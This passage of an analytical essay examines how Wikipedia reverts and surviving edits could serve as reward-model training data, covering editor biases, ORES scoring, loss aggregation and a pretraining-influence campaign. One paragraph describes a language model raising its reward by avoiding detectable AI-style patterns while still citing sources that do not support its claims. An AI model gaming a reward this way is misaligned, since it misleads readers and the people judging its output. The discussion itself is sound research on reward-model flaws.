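The rules on AI-written text are much newer. By late 2025, English Wikipedia had banned AI-generated images and the use of generative AI in talk-page discussions, according to *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, a Wiki Education review of that year. A policy covered in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* also let administrators delete some AI-generated articles without the usual discussion. On 24 November 2025, editors adopted a guideline against using language models to write new articles from scratch (quoted on Willison's technology blog, 2025).

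A much broader ban followed on 20 March 2026. Wikipedia's guideline now prohibits using large language models to generate or rewrite article text, with two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing, provided it adds no content, and may use one for translation under separate rules. The details were still unsettled that month. One copy of the guideline allows "refinements", while the version in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) allows only "basic copyedits".

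Earlier proposals to restrict AI-generated text on English Wikipedia failed because editors agreed that something should change but not on how, an administrator said in Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use* (2026). By March, editors were struggling with the number of reports about AI text, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. Editors voted 40 to 2 for a ban, Quartz reported, so about one in a thousand regular contributors took part in setting a rule for everyone. German Wikipedia had adopted a stricter ban a month earlier by a narrower margin, 208 votes to 108, according to The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content*.

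Editors have good reasons for the rule. At a panel described in Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026), Sage Ross, the organization's chief technology officer, said that current models can produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but usually fail to match a particular claim to its source. An art historian on the panel said he had found verifiability failures in every student passage that a detection program had flagged. Checking such text takes time, and Wikipedia's essay on large language models appeals to an informal social contract in which people put effort into their edits so that others don't have to clean up after them.

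Wikipedia is also concerned with where text comes from, apart from its quality. The headline of IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) describes the goal as a "purely human-written corpus". Under such a rule, an editor could remove a machine-written sentence and leave an identical one written by a person. Because the sentences are identical, no reward model could learn the distinction from them.

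Editors often have to guess whether a passage is AI-written. According to Wikipedia's WikiProject AI Cleanup guide, heavy users of language models can identify AI-written articles about 90% of the time, but editors should not put too much trust in their impressions. Even 90% accuracy can produce many false accusations. If 100 out of 1,000 new passages are AI-written and an editor judges 90% of each kind correctly, the editor will flag 90 of the AI passages and 90 of the 900 human ones, so half of the accusations will be false. Checking citations should make these judgments more accurate. The guideline requires more than stylistic signs for sanctions, but not for a single revert.

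Suspicion also falls more heavily on newcomers. Before the 2026 ban, Zhou and colleagues interviewed 16 editors who had used language models. Newcomers described quick rejections. One had an article draft criticised as soon as he posted it, and another removed all his ChatGPT text after an editor recognised it. Experienced editors knew what to check and rewrite, and their AI-assisted edits mostly passed without comment. One received praise for improving a section "better than he had ever seen before", and told the interviewers that ChatGPT had done it. The study is small and relies on self-reports, but it suggests that editors mostly revert AI text that they can recognise.

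These decisions would also affect training datasets unevenly. When an administrator deletes a whole article, its revisions disappear from the public history, so they produce no preference pairs. Askell and colleagues' method would miss a removal with the summary "AI-generated", because it looks for vandalism. A dataset built from every revert would include the removal, with the AI-written passage as the rejected text.

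Given enough such pairs, a reward model would probably learn to recognise the style. Li and colleagues saw something similar with image captions when a language model had written all the rejected ones. Wiki Education's review mentions bold words and bulleted lists in odd places as signs of AI text, and editors interviewed by Zhou and colleagues complained of promotional phrases. Scoring empty praise lower would be an improvement, but scoring lists lower would frustrate users who had asked an assistant for a list, and people who naturally write like a chatbot would get low scores for their own writing.

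A larger problem arises when a developer uses the score to train a language model. The model could raise its score by avoiding the patterns that identify text as AI-written, while still citing sources that don't support its claims. The experienced editors' unnoticed ChatGPT edits would make this more likely, because those edits would be among the preferred texts.

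## Whose edits are rejected most, and are they worse?

Wikipedia's editors reject edits by newcomers and people without accounts far more often than edits by established editors. Tran and colleagues measured the difference on English Wikipedia while studying people who edit through Tor. They found 11,363 edits that got past Wikipedia's block on Tor between 2007 and 2018, about 95% of them before 2014. For comparison, they randomly sampled the same number of edits per month from each of three other groups: unregistered editors not using Tor, people making their first edit with an account, and registered editors who had edited before.

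In the years up to 2013, other editors reverted 41% of edits to articles made through Tor, 35% of editors' first edits, 30% of edits by unregistered editors and 5.5% of edits by experienced registered editors. A beginner's edit was about six times as likely as an experienced registered editor's to become the rejected text in a preference pair. A reward model's builder would want this difference if beginners' edits are worse.

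### Judging edits without knowing the author

To check whether the groups whose edits were rejected most wrote worse edits, two of the researchers and two colleagues read a sample from each group in random order, using software that hid each edit's author. They called an edit damaging if they would want to remove it, for example because it was incorrect, sloppy or against Wikipedia's style. If they saw no sign of damage, they gave the editor the benefit of the doubt.

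| Group | Reverted by other editors, up to 2013 | Damaging, according to the blind readers |
|---|---|---|
| Tor users | 41.1% | 29.9% |
| First edits with an account | 35.2% | 35.4% |
| Unregistered editors | 30.3% | 27.9% |
| Experienced registered editors | 5.5% | 7.3% |

For first edits and unregistered editors, the two columns nearly match. Most of the gap between beginners and experienced editors therefore seems to come from the quality of their edits, at least by Wikipedia's standards. But the totals would also match if patrollers had missed ten bad edits and reverted ten good ones. The readers also didn't look anything up, so they could have judged an edit with a plausible but false date harmless. In a trial on 160 edits, pairs of readers agreed 80% of the time.

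Tor users are the exception, because the share of their edits that were reverted was 11 percentage points higher than the share that were damaging. Much of this gap came from fights in which Tor users often reverted other people. Editors let only 29% of those reverts stand, compared with 88% of reverts by experienced registered editors. Without these reverts, the share of Tor edits rejected falls to 36%, about the same as for first edits. Some people used Tor to get around the three-revert rule. Tran and colleagues found 30 violations by Tor users and only 13 in the three comparison groups combined.

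In a few reverts, editors openly showed suspicion of the author. Of the 2,124 reverts of Tor edits that had an edit summary, 7.6% mentioned something related to using Tor, such as "proxy", "log in" or "sock" (short for sock puppet, an extra account used to pose as another person). The true share of reverts involving suspicion may be higher, since editors who distrust an address don't have to say so.

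The researchers also counted how many of the words and pieces of formatting added by each edit remained over the next seven revisions. The average was 547 for Tor users, 282 for unregistered editors, 456 for first edits and 836 for experienced editors. A few very large edits pull these averages up, and the median in the first three groups was mostly below 10. The measure therefore reflects how much people write as well as how good their writing is.

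In the third test, Wikipedia's damage-detection software scored every edit as if the editor had just opened an account. It gave Tor edits an average 60% chance of being non-damaging, compared with 57% for first edits and 72% for experienced editors' edits. Experienced editors did much better than the other two groups in all three tests, and Tor users never did worse than people making a first edit. For the blind reading, the paper describes first edits as not significantly worse than Tor edits, but its results table marks the difference as significant.

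After 2013, when the block worked better, the revert rate for Tor edits fell to 28%, between the 25% for unregistered editors and the 30% for first edits. This figure is based on only 536 Tor edits.

### Three causes of a revert

Suppose an unregistered editor adds the unsourced sentence "The library has 212 seats" to the article on Ilse Varga's Harbour Library, and an editor with ten years' experience adds the same sentence to an article about another library. If someone reverts only the first edit, the text can't explain the difference. The patroller may have distrusted an editor without an account, or nobody may have checked the second article.

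A simple model separates these causes. Let b be the share of a group's edits that are bad and c the chance that someone checks an edit. Let h be the chance that the checker reverts a bad edit, and f the chance that the checker reverts a good one. Then

P(revert) = c × [ b × h + (1 − b) × f ].

Worse text raises b, and closer scrutiny raises c. Suspicion of the author raises f, and perhaps h as well.

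Suppose 20% of a group's edits are bad. If editors check half of the group's edits and revert 90% of the bad ones they see and 5% of the good ones, they revert 11% of the group's edits. If they check every edit, the revert rate doubles to 22%. If they still check half but are suspicious enough to revert 30% of the good edits they see, the rate is 21%.

The last two rates are almost the same, but they would produce very different training data. Under full scrutiny, 18% of the reverted edits were good, compared with 57% under suspicion. In the second case, more than half of the preference pairs would have the wrong text as the winner.

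Checking beginners' edits more closely adds fewer wrong labels, but it still distorts a dataset. If patrollers check beginners' edits but not established editors' edits, the established editors' mistakes stay in the articles. Any labeling method that counts surviving edits as approved then labels those mistakes as good.

### Did editors revert women more often?

*WP:Clubhouse?* (Lam, Uduwage and colleagues, 2011) compared men and women on English Wikipedia, using the gender that 113,848 editors had stated in their account settings or on their profile pages. The study looked at article edits that someone reverted within a week, leaving out reverts that seemed to repair vandalism.

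Other editors reverted 7.0% of women's first edits and 5.0% of men's. For the second and third edits, the rates were 6.0% for women and 4.4% for men, and for the fourth to seventh they were 4.7% and 4.0%. From the eighth edit on, the rates did not differ reliably.

Women also stopped editing sooner than men, and editors of either gender left sooner if others had reverted their first day's work. Newly joined women faced more reverts, but the study found no sign that a revert increased their chance of leaving more than it did men's.

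Lam and colleagues conclude that the gender gap seems to come more from these extra reverts than from women reacting more strongly to them. But their own figures suggest that neither explains much of why women left sooner. In their model, an editor who has every edit reverted on the first day leaves at 1.39 times the rate of an editor who has none reverted. Having two percentage points more of their edits reverted should therefore multiply women's rate of leaving by e^(0.332 × 0.02), or about 1.007. Yet women left at 1.28 times the rate of men with the same share of reverted edits.

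The study can't show whether the women's early edits were worse, because nobody read them without knowing the author. Closer scrutiny is a plausible explanation for the rejections. Among heavily edited articles, administrators had protected 5.2% of those with the highest share of women editors, compared with 2.4% of those with the lowest. Administrators tend to protect pages that people argue over or vandalise, so more editors are probably watching them. Suspicion of women as such is harder to establish because only 2.8% of editors had stated their gender, although a username or choice of topic may suggest it.

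That 2.8% is also the study's main weakness. The share was 35% among people with at least 1,000 edits, so the sample leans towards those who stayed. Women in the sample had a larger share of their first seven edits reverted as vandalism (3.3%, compared with 2.1% for men), and administrators had indefinitely blocked a slightly larger share of women than men. This surprised the researchers, who suggested that some troublemakers may lie about their gender. If so, the same people could also have raised the revert rate for women's other edits.

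All of these reverts happened before February 2010. The later research described in StoryData's *Wiki... Women?*, a data journalism feature, is mostly about why women leave. It covers 5,558 people who began editing the Catalan, Galician, Basque or Spanish editions between 2018 and 2022. Women tended to stop sooner than men, especially in the first few weeks, which supports the older finding. In interviews, women editors mentioned a lack of time and a fear of having their work questioned. The research doesn't show whether editors still revert new women more often than new men.

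### Biographies of women nominated for deletion

Editors can also reject a whole article. A 2023 study by David Ramírez-Ordóñez and Núria Ferran-Ferrer examined the discussions in which editors decide whether to delete biographies. According to StoryData, more people voted when the subject was a woman, because women editors joined to defend the article with arguments or sources.

The feature also makes the stronger claim that editors delete articles about women faster than they create new ones, but it gives no rates. The sentence it quotes from the study compares deleted articles with those "created again", which may refer only to deleted articles that somebody later rewrote. The evidence is therefore stronger for the extra debate than for any difference in how often editors delete biographies of men and women.

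Even a clear difference in deletion rates could have any of the three causes. Editors usually argue about whether a person is notable enough for an article and whether good sources exist, and newspapers have written less about many women than about comparable men. Donna Strickland, a laser physicist, is the best-known case. Reviewers rejected a draft article about her because it had too few reliable sources. When she won a Nobel Prize in 2018 for research she had already done, press coverage of her increased and an article appeared immediately.

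Deleted pages produce no preference pairs, so a reward model isn't trained on deleted biographies and doesn't learn to give them low scores. It just has fewer examples of writing about people like their subjects. Deletion discussions stay public, so a builder could recover the verdict and the reasons for it, but not the article that editors were judging.

The biographies that survive proposed deletion may also be unusual. If editors add sources to save an article about a woman, those additions can enter the dataset as approved edits, while an article about an equally obscure man may never have had to meet the same standard.

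### ORES, a model that scores edits

Wikipedia has used programs similar to an edit-trained reward model for years. ORES, the Objective Revision Evaluation Service, estimates the probability that an edit is damaging. The score is meant to help patrollers find bad edits, and nobody uses it to train a writing model. In some ways, ORES's training data are better than reverts. Halfaker and Geiger (2020), in *ORES*, describe how volunteers label sample edits on a screen that hides the author, so each label comes from someone who looked at the change and answered a question about it.

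The volunteers judge separately whether the edit is damaging and whether the editor meant well. Patrollers had asked for this distinction because they wanted to treat vandals and confused beginners differently, and a revert alone doesn't show which of the two made the edit.

ORES's damage model for English Wikipedia used 19,445 labelled edits, of which 743 were damaging. At one setting, it flags about 12% of edits for review and catches 75% of the damaging ones. Only about one in five flagged edits is damaging. That is acceptable when a person makes the final decision, but no person reviews each score from a reward model.

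The volunteers could not see who made an edit, but ORES uses information about the editor in its scores, including whether they have an account and how old it is. Halfaker and Geiger had ORES score one edit twice, changing only whether the editor was registered. The estimated probability of damage was 6.1% for a registered editor and 8.8% for an unregistered one. Unregistered editors make more damaging edits on average, so their status is evidence of damage, but using it also raises the damage scores of careful unregistered editors.

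ORES can also misjudge edits because of particular words. On Italian Wikipedia, it treated "ha" as a sign of vandalism because vandals often type laughter, but "ha" is also Italian for "has". Patrollers there noticed the pattern within hours, after one of them set up a page for reporting mistakes. On Basque Wikipedia, editors thought a related model, which scores whole articles, gave too much weight to category links. Removing that input slightly lowered the model's measured accuracy, but editors said the new scores better matched their idea of quality.

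Tran and colleagues compared ORES with their blind readers using AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random bad edit as worse than a random good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. When ORES treated every author as new, its AUC was 0.81 on edits by unregistered editors but only 0.66, its lowest, on edits by experienced registered editors, the group patrollers trust most.

### A successor trained on reverts in 47 languages

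A newer model is closer still to an edit-derived reward, because it learns from reverts. Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues (2023), in *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia*, trained it on edits in 47 languages from the first half of 2022 and tested it on edits from the following week. They left out bots' edits, new pages and reverts that the next edit undid. The model uses language models to score the text that an edit adds, removes or changes, then combines those scores with facts about the edit and, in some versions, about the editor.

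To measure fairness, the researchers used the disparate impact ratio:

ratio = share of unregistered editors' edits flagged / share of registered editors' edits flagged.

They compared the model with ORES in the languages that ORES already covered:

| Method | AUC | Disparate impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Flag every unregistered edit | 0.75 | Not reported |
| ORES | 0.84 | 20.0 |
| New model without facts about the editor | 0.84 | 3.1 |
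| New model with facts about the editor | 0.88 | 9.5 |
| Editors' actual reverts | Does not apply | 7.9 |

The full model is more accurate than ORES and much less lopsided. It does about as well in the languages ORES didn't cover, with an AUC of 0.87. Its most influential input is still whether the author is registered.

Trokhymovych and colleagues consider a model's ratio better the closer it is to 7.9, the ratio in the real reverts. That makes sense for predicting what editors will do, but as a standard of fairness it assumes that editors already treat both groups correctly. If suspicion accounts for part of the 7.9, a model that matched it exactly would reproduce the effect of that suspicion.

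The ratio of 3.1 doesn't prove that the rest is prejudice, because a model with less information about an edit is worse at separating good edits from bad ones. This model also can't check whether a claim is true. Still, the version without information about the editor was as accurate as ORES, which had it. That is encouraging for reward models, which usually get only text.

One part of the new model uses only a page's title to predict how often editors revert changes to that page. An edit can therefore get a worse score because it is on a closely watched or often vandalised page. Preference pairs partly avoid this problem because both texts in a pair come from the same page, so the title can't be used to predict which one won, but more of the pairs still come from heavily policed pages.

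### Did flagging make patrollers fairer?

Many patrollers see ORES scores as coloured flags in the list of recent changes. An edit gets a flag such as "maybe damaging" or "likely damaging" once its score passes a threshold. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2021) used a regression discontinuity to measure the effect of these flags in 23 language editions between January 2019 and March 2020. It compared edits that scored just below a threshold with edits that scored just above it. Two such edits should be about equally good, so a sudden jump in reverts at the threshold is probably an effect of the flag.

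The jumps were large. For English Wikipedia, the researchers' model puts the chance of a revert at under 6% just below the "maybe damaging" threshold and about 17% just above it. Results for the two groups of editors at the lower two thresholds were as follows:

| Threshold | Unregistered editors, without and with a flag | Registered editors, without and with a flag |
|---|---|---|
| "Maybe damaging" | 13.5% and 19.2% | 4.6% and 14.3% |
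| "Likely damaging" | 33.5% and 50.2% | 15.5% and 44.5% |

The flags narrowed the gap in revert rates between unregistered and registered editors from 9 percentage points to 5 at the first threshold, and from 18 to 6 at the second. The gap narrowed because patrollers began to revert registered editors' edits that they would otherwise have let through, not because they reverted unregistered editors less often.

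This result did not hold at the highest threshold, "very likely damaging", where a flag raised the odds of a revert slightly more for unregistered editors than for registered ones. Far fewer edits score that high. Flags also widened the gap in revert rates between registered editors with a profile page and those without one, which beginners often lack. At the lowest threshold, a flag raised the revert rate from 5.6% to 18.1% for those without a page, but only from 4.0% to 7.4% for those with one.

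TeBlunthuis and colleagues also checked how often a third person undid a revert, which suggests that the revert was a mistake. For unregistered editors, flags slightly lowered the share of reverts undone this way at the two higher thresholds, from 3.1% to 2.8% and from 3.3% to 2.9%. They found no clear change for people without profile pages. The share of disputed reverts therefore did not rise with the number of reverts.

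The revert rates for unflagged edits are the best evidence here that reverts depend on more than the text. At the same ORES score, editors reverted unregistered people's edits about three times as often as registered people's at the first threshold and twice as often at the second. ORES rates unregistered editors too harshly, so at any given score their edits should be slightly better than those of registered editors. The study doesn't show whether the gap comes from suspicion of unregistered editors or closer scrutiny of their edits, and the groups may differ in ways that ORES misses.

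The jump at the threshold also shows that survival is a weak sign of approval. Two edits of about the same quality can have very different chances of being reverted because one scored slightly higher and got a coloured dot. A dataset built from these years would label the flagged edit as rejected and might label the other as good.

### When newcomers revert themselves

Some reverts involve no disagreement. In *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?*, Zhou, Chen and Budak (2026) studied two weeks of article edits by newcomers to English Wikipedia who had asked a volunteer mentor a question. Of these edits, 12,666 were reverted within 48 hours, 1,375 of them (11%) by the newcomers who had made them.

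Most newcomers who reverted their own edits were correcting small mistakes, such as broken formatting, or making test edits. The median time to a revert was 1 minute when newcomers reverted themselves and 105 minutes when someone else did. Zhou and colleagues dropped both the self-reverted edit and its revert, because together they leave the page unchanged and no other editor has judged the edit.

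When editors undo their own test edits, the resulting pairs add fairly mild noise to a reward model's training data. The restored text is often better, because the test edit broke the formatting. But an editor who undoes a test hasn't decided that the new words were worse, and counting these cases as rejections makes the community look harsher towards newcomers than it is. They also make speed a poor sign of vandalism, because some of the fastest reverts are editors undoing their own changes.

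Self-reverts are easy to remove when both edits come from the same account. They are harder to identify in older data for unregistered editors, because if someone's IP address changed between the mistake and the correction, the edit history looks as if one person reverted another.

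## Whose judgements does the reward model inherit?

The judgements that remain after a builder removes self-reverts and empty labels still come from people who disagree. The training loss weights each group of editors in proportion to the number of its decisions that remain in the dataset. The more the groups disagree, the more this weighting matters.

### How the loss averages a disagreement

Suppose many articles about buildings raise the same question. Version 1 leaves out residents' complaints about the building, and version 2 includes them. Suppose also that the reward model treats all these disputes as alike, so it learns a single score gap, d, which is version 1's score minus version 2's. If P is the share of labels that favour version 1, the average Bradley-Terry loss is

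loss = −P log σ(d) − (1 − P) log σ(−d).

The slope of this curve at any d is σ(d) − P. Widening the gap lowers the loss while the predicted chance σ(d) is below P and raises it after that, so the minimum is where σ(d) = P, or d = log(P / (1 − P)).

P is itself an average over groups of editors:

P = w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2 + …,

where p_g is the share of group g's decisions that favour version 1 and w_g is the group's decision weight. That weight has three ingredients:

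w_g = n_g × a_g × t_g / (sum of n × a × t over all groups).

Here n_g is the number of editors in group g, a_g is the number of relevant edits each editor views, and t_g is the chance that an editor who views an edit acts on it in a way the dataset records.

Suppose there are two groups of 100 editors. In a month, each editor in group A looks at 30 edits about complaints and acts on 30% of them, while each editor in group B looks at 10 and acts on 10%. Group A makes 900 decisions and group B makes 100, so A has 90% of the decision weight with half the editors. If A favours leaving the complaints out in 60% of its decisions and B in 20%, the overall share in favour of leaving them out is P = 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56. The model learns a reward gap of 0.24 in favour of articles without the complaints.

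If both groups had equal weight, P would be 0.40 and the gap −0.41. The ranking reverses, although nobody has changed their mind.

On obvious vandalism, the two groups would mostly agree. Suppose A prefers the clean text in 99% of its decisions and B in 97%:

| Group A's weight | Complaints: share for leaving them out | Score gap | Vandalism: share for the clean text | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
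| 90% | 56% | 0.24 | 98.8% | 4.41 |
| 75% | 50% | 0 | 98.5% | 4.18 |
| 50% | 40% | −0.41 | 98.0% | 3.89 |

A weighted average always lies between its lowest and highest ingredients, so no weights can reverse a ranking on which every group is on the same side of 50%. With two groups, the effect of changing the weights is

change in P = (change in A's weight) × (p_A − p_B).

This comes to 16 percentage points for the complaints (0.4 × 0.4) and 0.8 points for the vandalism (0.4 × 0.02).

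### When the average is wrong

The derivation assumes that every label counts equally, that training reaches the lowest possible loss, and that the model treats the disputes as alike. If the model instead learns one gap for hospitals and another for libraries, the gap for hospitals depends on the weights of the people who edit articles about hospitals. A group that makes 1% of all decisions could therefore have most of the weight on one subject.

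The shares p_g describe recorded decisions, which can differ from what a group's members think. If half of a group wants the complaints removed and acts three times as often as the other half, 75% of the group's decisions will favour removal. Editors who are happy with an article usually record no decision.

If every revert in a long edit war becomes a preference pair, each side's version is preferred in close to 50% of the pairs, even with 20 editors on one side and two on the other, because the two sides take turns reverting each other. A share such as 56% has to come from similar disputes on many pages.

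A small gap can still have a large effect once a developer uses the score to train a writing model. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the usual procedure, which ideally changes the chance of each text to

new chance ∝ old chance × e^(β × score),

where β sets how strongly training pushes towards high scores. If the writing model starts out equally likely to produce either version, β = 1 gives version 1 a chance of 56%, matching the labels. With β = 10, the chance is 92%. A slim majority of decisions would have become something close to a rule.

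Developers can also exaggerate a majority before training starts. Halpern and colleagues note that many keep only the raters' majority vote. In the example, that would turn 56% into 100%, and the loss would keep falling as the gap grew, without limit.

### A third version can change the winner

Articles usually go through more than two versions, which makes the average more complicated. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) shows that when the people behind the labels differ in ways that are missing from the model's input, the Bradley-Terry loss combines their preferences by Borda count, which scores each text by its average chance of winning against a randomly chosen alternative.

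Suppose one group makes 55% of the decisions and ranks an admiring description of a building first, a plain one second and a hostile one last. The other group makes 45% and ranks the plain description first, the hostile one second and the admiring one last. If the dataset contains only the admiring and plain versions, the admiring one wins 55% of the time. If the dataset also contains the hostile version, the plain one has the highest score. It wins 45% of the time against the admiring version and 100% against the hostile one, since both groups prefer it, for an average of 72.5%. The admiring version wins 55% of the time against each of the others.

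The bad texts that a builder keeps can determine how the model ranks two good ones. Halpern and colleagues say that the Borda rule tends to favour texts that most people find acceptable over texts that some love and others hate. Critics complain that it rewards blandness, which is probably a smaller fault in an encyclopedia than in an assistant.

The theorem doesn't fit Wikipedia exactly because it assumes that any text may be compared with any other, while most edit-derived pairs compare a revision with the one just before it. Frequently vandalised pages also supply many nearly identical pairs. Halpern and colleagues warn that near-duplicates can change the learned scores even when they add no information about what people want.

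### Vandalism reverts and surviving edits

Askell and colleagues' dataset uses only reverts of suspected vandalism. Most of its judgements come from patrollers who write standard edit summaries, and perhaps from ClueBot NG. These patrollers are an unusual group, but that hardly matters for most of the pairs, because nearly everyone would make the same choice.

The exceptions are reverts in which an editor called an ordinary disagreement vandalism. Suppose 5% of the 1.4 million pairs, or 70,000, were of this kind. The other 95% would not cancel out their effect, because a flexible model can learn to distinguish a paragraph of criticism from a string of obscenities. It would learn how to judge criticism from those 70,000 pairs, which would reflect the judgement of people willing to call an opponent a vandal.

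A dataset of all surviving edits, like the one Schick and colleagues used for PEER, contains far more disagreements about emphasis and wording, so it matters more how much each editor influences the dataset. Editors have more influence if they make many edits and those edits last. In Tran and colleagues' samples up to 2013, experienced editors' edits were about 1.5 times as likely as first edits to avoid being reverted, and so to enter such a dataset as improvements. Much of that difference reflects quality, but the dataset would also leave out newcomers' good edits that other editors wrongly reverted.

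The builder sets these weights by choosing a recipe, often without calculating them. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) make the organisation that builds the application responsible for explaining whose preferences count, and by how much. For edit-derived rewards, that explanation would have to cover the choice of both edits and model.

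### Authors, rule-writers and sources

Decision weight measures only the influence of the person who chose between two texts. The author, the people who wrote the rules and the publishers of the sources affect the label in other ways.

An author decides which texts are available to choose from. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that people giving feedback cannot select a viewpoint that nobody has offered them. In a revert, the reviewer usually restores someone else's words, so a patroller with 5,000 reverts may strongly influence which versions the model prefers, while thousands of other people supply the style. When a builder instead treats a surviving edit as an improvement, the person who rejected the old wording usually also wrote the new one.

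Rules can move every group in the same direction. Suppose editors follow a sourcing rule in 80% of their decisions about complaints and their own preferences in the other 20%. If no reliable source has reported the complaints, the rule favours leaving them out. Group A, which prefers to leave them out 60% of the time, then does so in 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 92% of its decisions. Group B, which prefers to leave them out 20% of the time, does so in 84%. The weighted average is 91.2% if A has 90% of the weight and 88% if the weights are equal, so the version without the complaints ranks higher whichever group is more active. Both groups leave the complaints out more often than not once editors follow the rule in more than 37.5% of their decisions.

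If a newspaper then reports the complaints and the rule now favours including them, the shares for leaving them out fall to 12% in group A and 4% in group B. With A at 90% of the weight, the average drops from 91.2% to 11.2%, a change of 80 percentage points. Changing the groups' weights moved it by about 3. The numbers are invented, but in this example people with no decision weight can affect the result more than the editors who clicked the button.

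Rules have less of this effect when they leave room for judgement. Editors on both sides of the war in Ukraine, for example, found rules to cite. Some shared preferences may not be in any rule. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied judgements that people had already made for their own reasons, such as editors' choices of news stories, decisions to accept academic papers and votes on jokes. They compared models trained directly on the texts and judgements with models that used only computer checks and written criteria.

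Spangher and colleagues found that written criteria and checks accounted for at least 85% of the predictable preference in coding, mathematics, law and journalism, and 61% to 85% in peer review, humour and fiction. The unexplained part tended to be larger when more people took part in the judgement. They did not study Wikipedia, whose explicit rules probably make it more like journalism than fiction. But their result suggests that a reward model trained on edits could learn editors' shared habits as well as the policies they cite.

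### What the base model contributes

A reward model also starts with what its underlying language model has learned. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested how much of this remains after reward training. They had ten reward models score every possible one-token answer (a token is a word or part of one) to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Google's Gemma ranked words about relationships, such as "love", higher than those built on Meta's Llama did, and ranked words about individual achievement lower.

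Differences in the preference data could have caused this, so the researchers trained their own reward models on both base models with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed early in training and then stopped shrinking. In tests with different amounts of data, they needed roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more to remove most of it. When they added a third base model, Alibaba's Qwen, even 100,000 pairs did not close its gap with the other two.

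The 70,000 disputed pairs imagined above are spread over thousands of subjects. If Christian and colleagues' results carry over, then on many contested questions a reward model trained on these pairs could reflect its base model's associations more than the judgements of any group of editors. Training on 1.4 million pairs wouldn't necessarily change this, because most of those pairs concern vandalism.

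Askell and colleagues' method might preserve more of the base model than usual because it trains the reward model to keep predicting text. Christian and colleagues found a large remaining gap in two reward models trained on more than 630,000 pairs with a method that also protects the ability to write. They caution that they did not isolate the effect of that method.

### An animal-welfare campaign on Wikipedia

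Wikipedia's editors also affect the base model, because most developers include Wikipedia in the base model's training text. In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) studied whether a small campaign can have a measurable effect this way. The Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a loose group of advocates, made 125 edits to 115 articles, adding sourced material about animal welfare to pages on subjects such as restaurant chains, supermarkets and politicians. Gnauck belongs to the campaign, and Brazilek works for an organisation that promotes compassion towards animals in AI.

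The researchers wrote 80 questions about animal welfare and 90 other questions about the same companies and people, such as how many stores a supermarket has. They then ran three tests on small versions of Llama.

For the first, they paired 36 animal-welfare sections with 36 other sections from the same articles. They compared how training on each section and on each question would change an 8-billion-parameter model. Animal-welfare sections made up 68% of the five closest matches for the animal-welfare questions and 52% for the other questions, compared with 50% expected by chance in both cases.

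For the second, they trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 118 of the campaign's passages and 118 random Wikipedia passages, then estimated how much worse it would predict each question if they had left out a given passage. They ran this five times, with the passages in a different order each time. In every run, the ten most influential passages for animal-welfare questions came from the campaign, compared with four to six of the top ten for the other questions. The passages that ranked highest most consistently contained concrete details, such as a company's dated promise to stop selling eggs from caged hens.

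The third test trained one copy of the small model on the campaign's passages and another on the random ones. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next word. On animal-welfare text, it was 8.4 for the first copy, 12.4 for the second and 11.9 for the untrained model. The paper's abstract describes this text as held-out, but according to its account of the method, the models were tested on the same two sets of passages used in training. If so, the result shows mainly that the model had learned those passages.

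All three tests support the modest conclusion that text about animal welfare affects how a model predicts text about animal welfare. The researchers acknowledge that they did not compare the campaign's text with animal-welfare text by other people, so they can't separate the effect of the campaign's point of view from the effect of its subject. They measured prediction and didn't test whether a chatbot became more sympathetic to animals.

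The paper also argues that the effect would be only two to five times weaker in the largest models, based on a comparison of the sizes of the models' original training sets. But the campaign's passages made up half of the 236 documents in the second test's training set, and in the third test one copy of the model trained on nothing else. They would be a far smaller share of a real training set. The paper's claim that the 125 edits have already changed how leading models discuss animal welfare goes well beyond its evidence.

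None of this concerns rewards. The campaign's influence on an edit-derived reward would depend on how the training data was selected. In a dataset of vandalism reverts, one of the campaign's additions would appear in the rejected text if an editor had reverted it as suspected vandalism. It could also appear in the preferred text if someone had restored a section that a vandal had damaged. Otherwise it would be absent. In a dataset of 7 million surviving edits, the campaign's 125 edits would be less than 0.002% of the total. But if only 75 other edits dealt with the same question, the campaign would account for 125 of 200 edits, or 62.5% of the weight on that question.

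### Measuring whose opinions reward models reflect

Researchers have begun to compare reward models' scores with people's opinions. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gave seven openly available reward models questions from American opinion surveys and turned the scores into shares:

share of answer c = e^(score of c) / (sum of e^score over all answers).

Elle then compared these shares with the answers of 60 groups, defined by traits such as age, income, religion and political party. The models differed a lot in how well they matched respondents overall. On a second dataset, of people's conversations with chatbots, their scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. But the order of the groups, from closest match to furthest, was similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67. The closest matches were with people from the American South and people with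 less formal education.

That is almost the opposite of what a survey of Wikipedia's editors might suggest, but these were general-purpose reward models. The method may also explain part of the pattern. A reward model that scores all answers about the same will give each a similar share, so it will look closest to whichever group is most evenly divided. Such a match would be weak evidence of shared values.

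A more direct test changes only who gives the feedback. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of identical language models on simulated preferences based on survey answers. One copy learned from an audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, the other from the reverse. On 160 new questions that divide the parties, the two copies of a small Qwen model chose different answers 41% of the time, compared with 21% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and 12% for Mistral-7B. The average difference was in the expected political direction in all five runs with each model.

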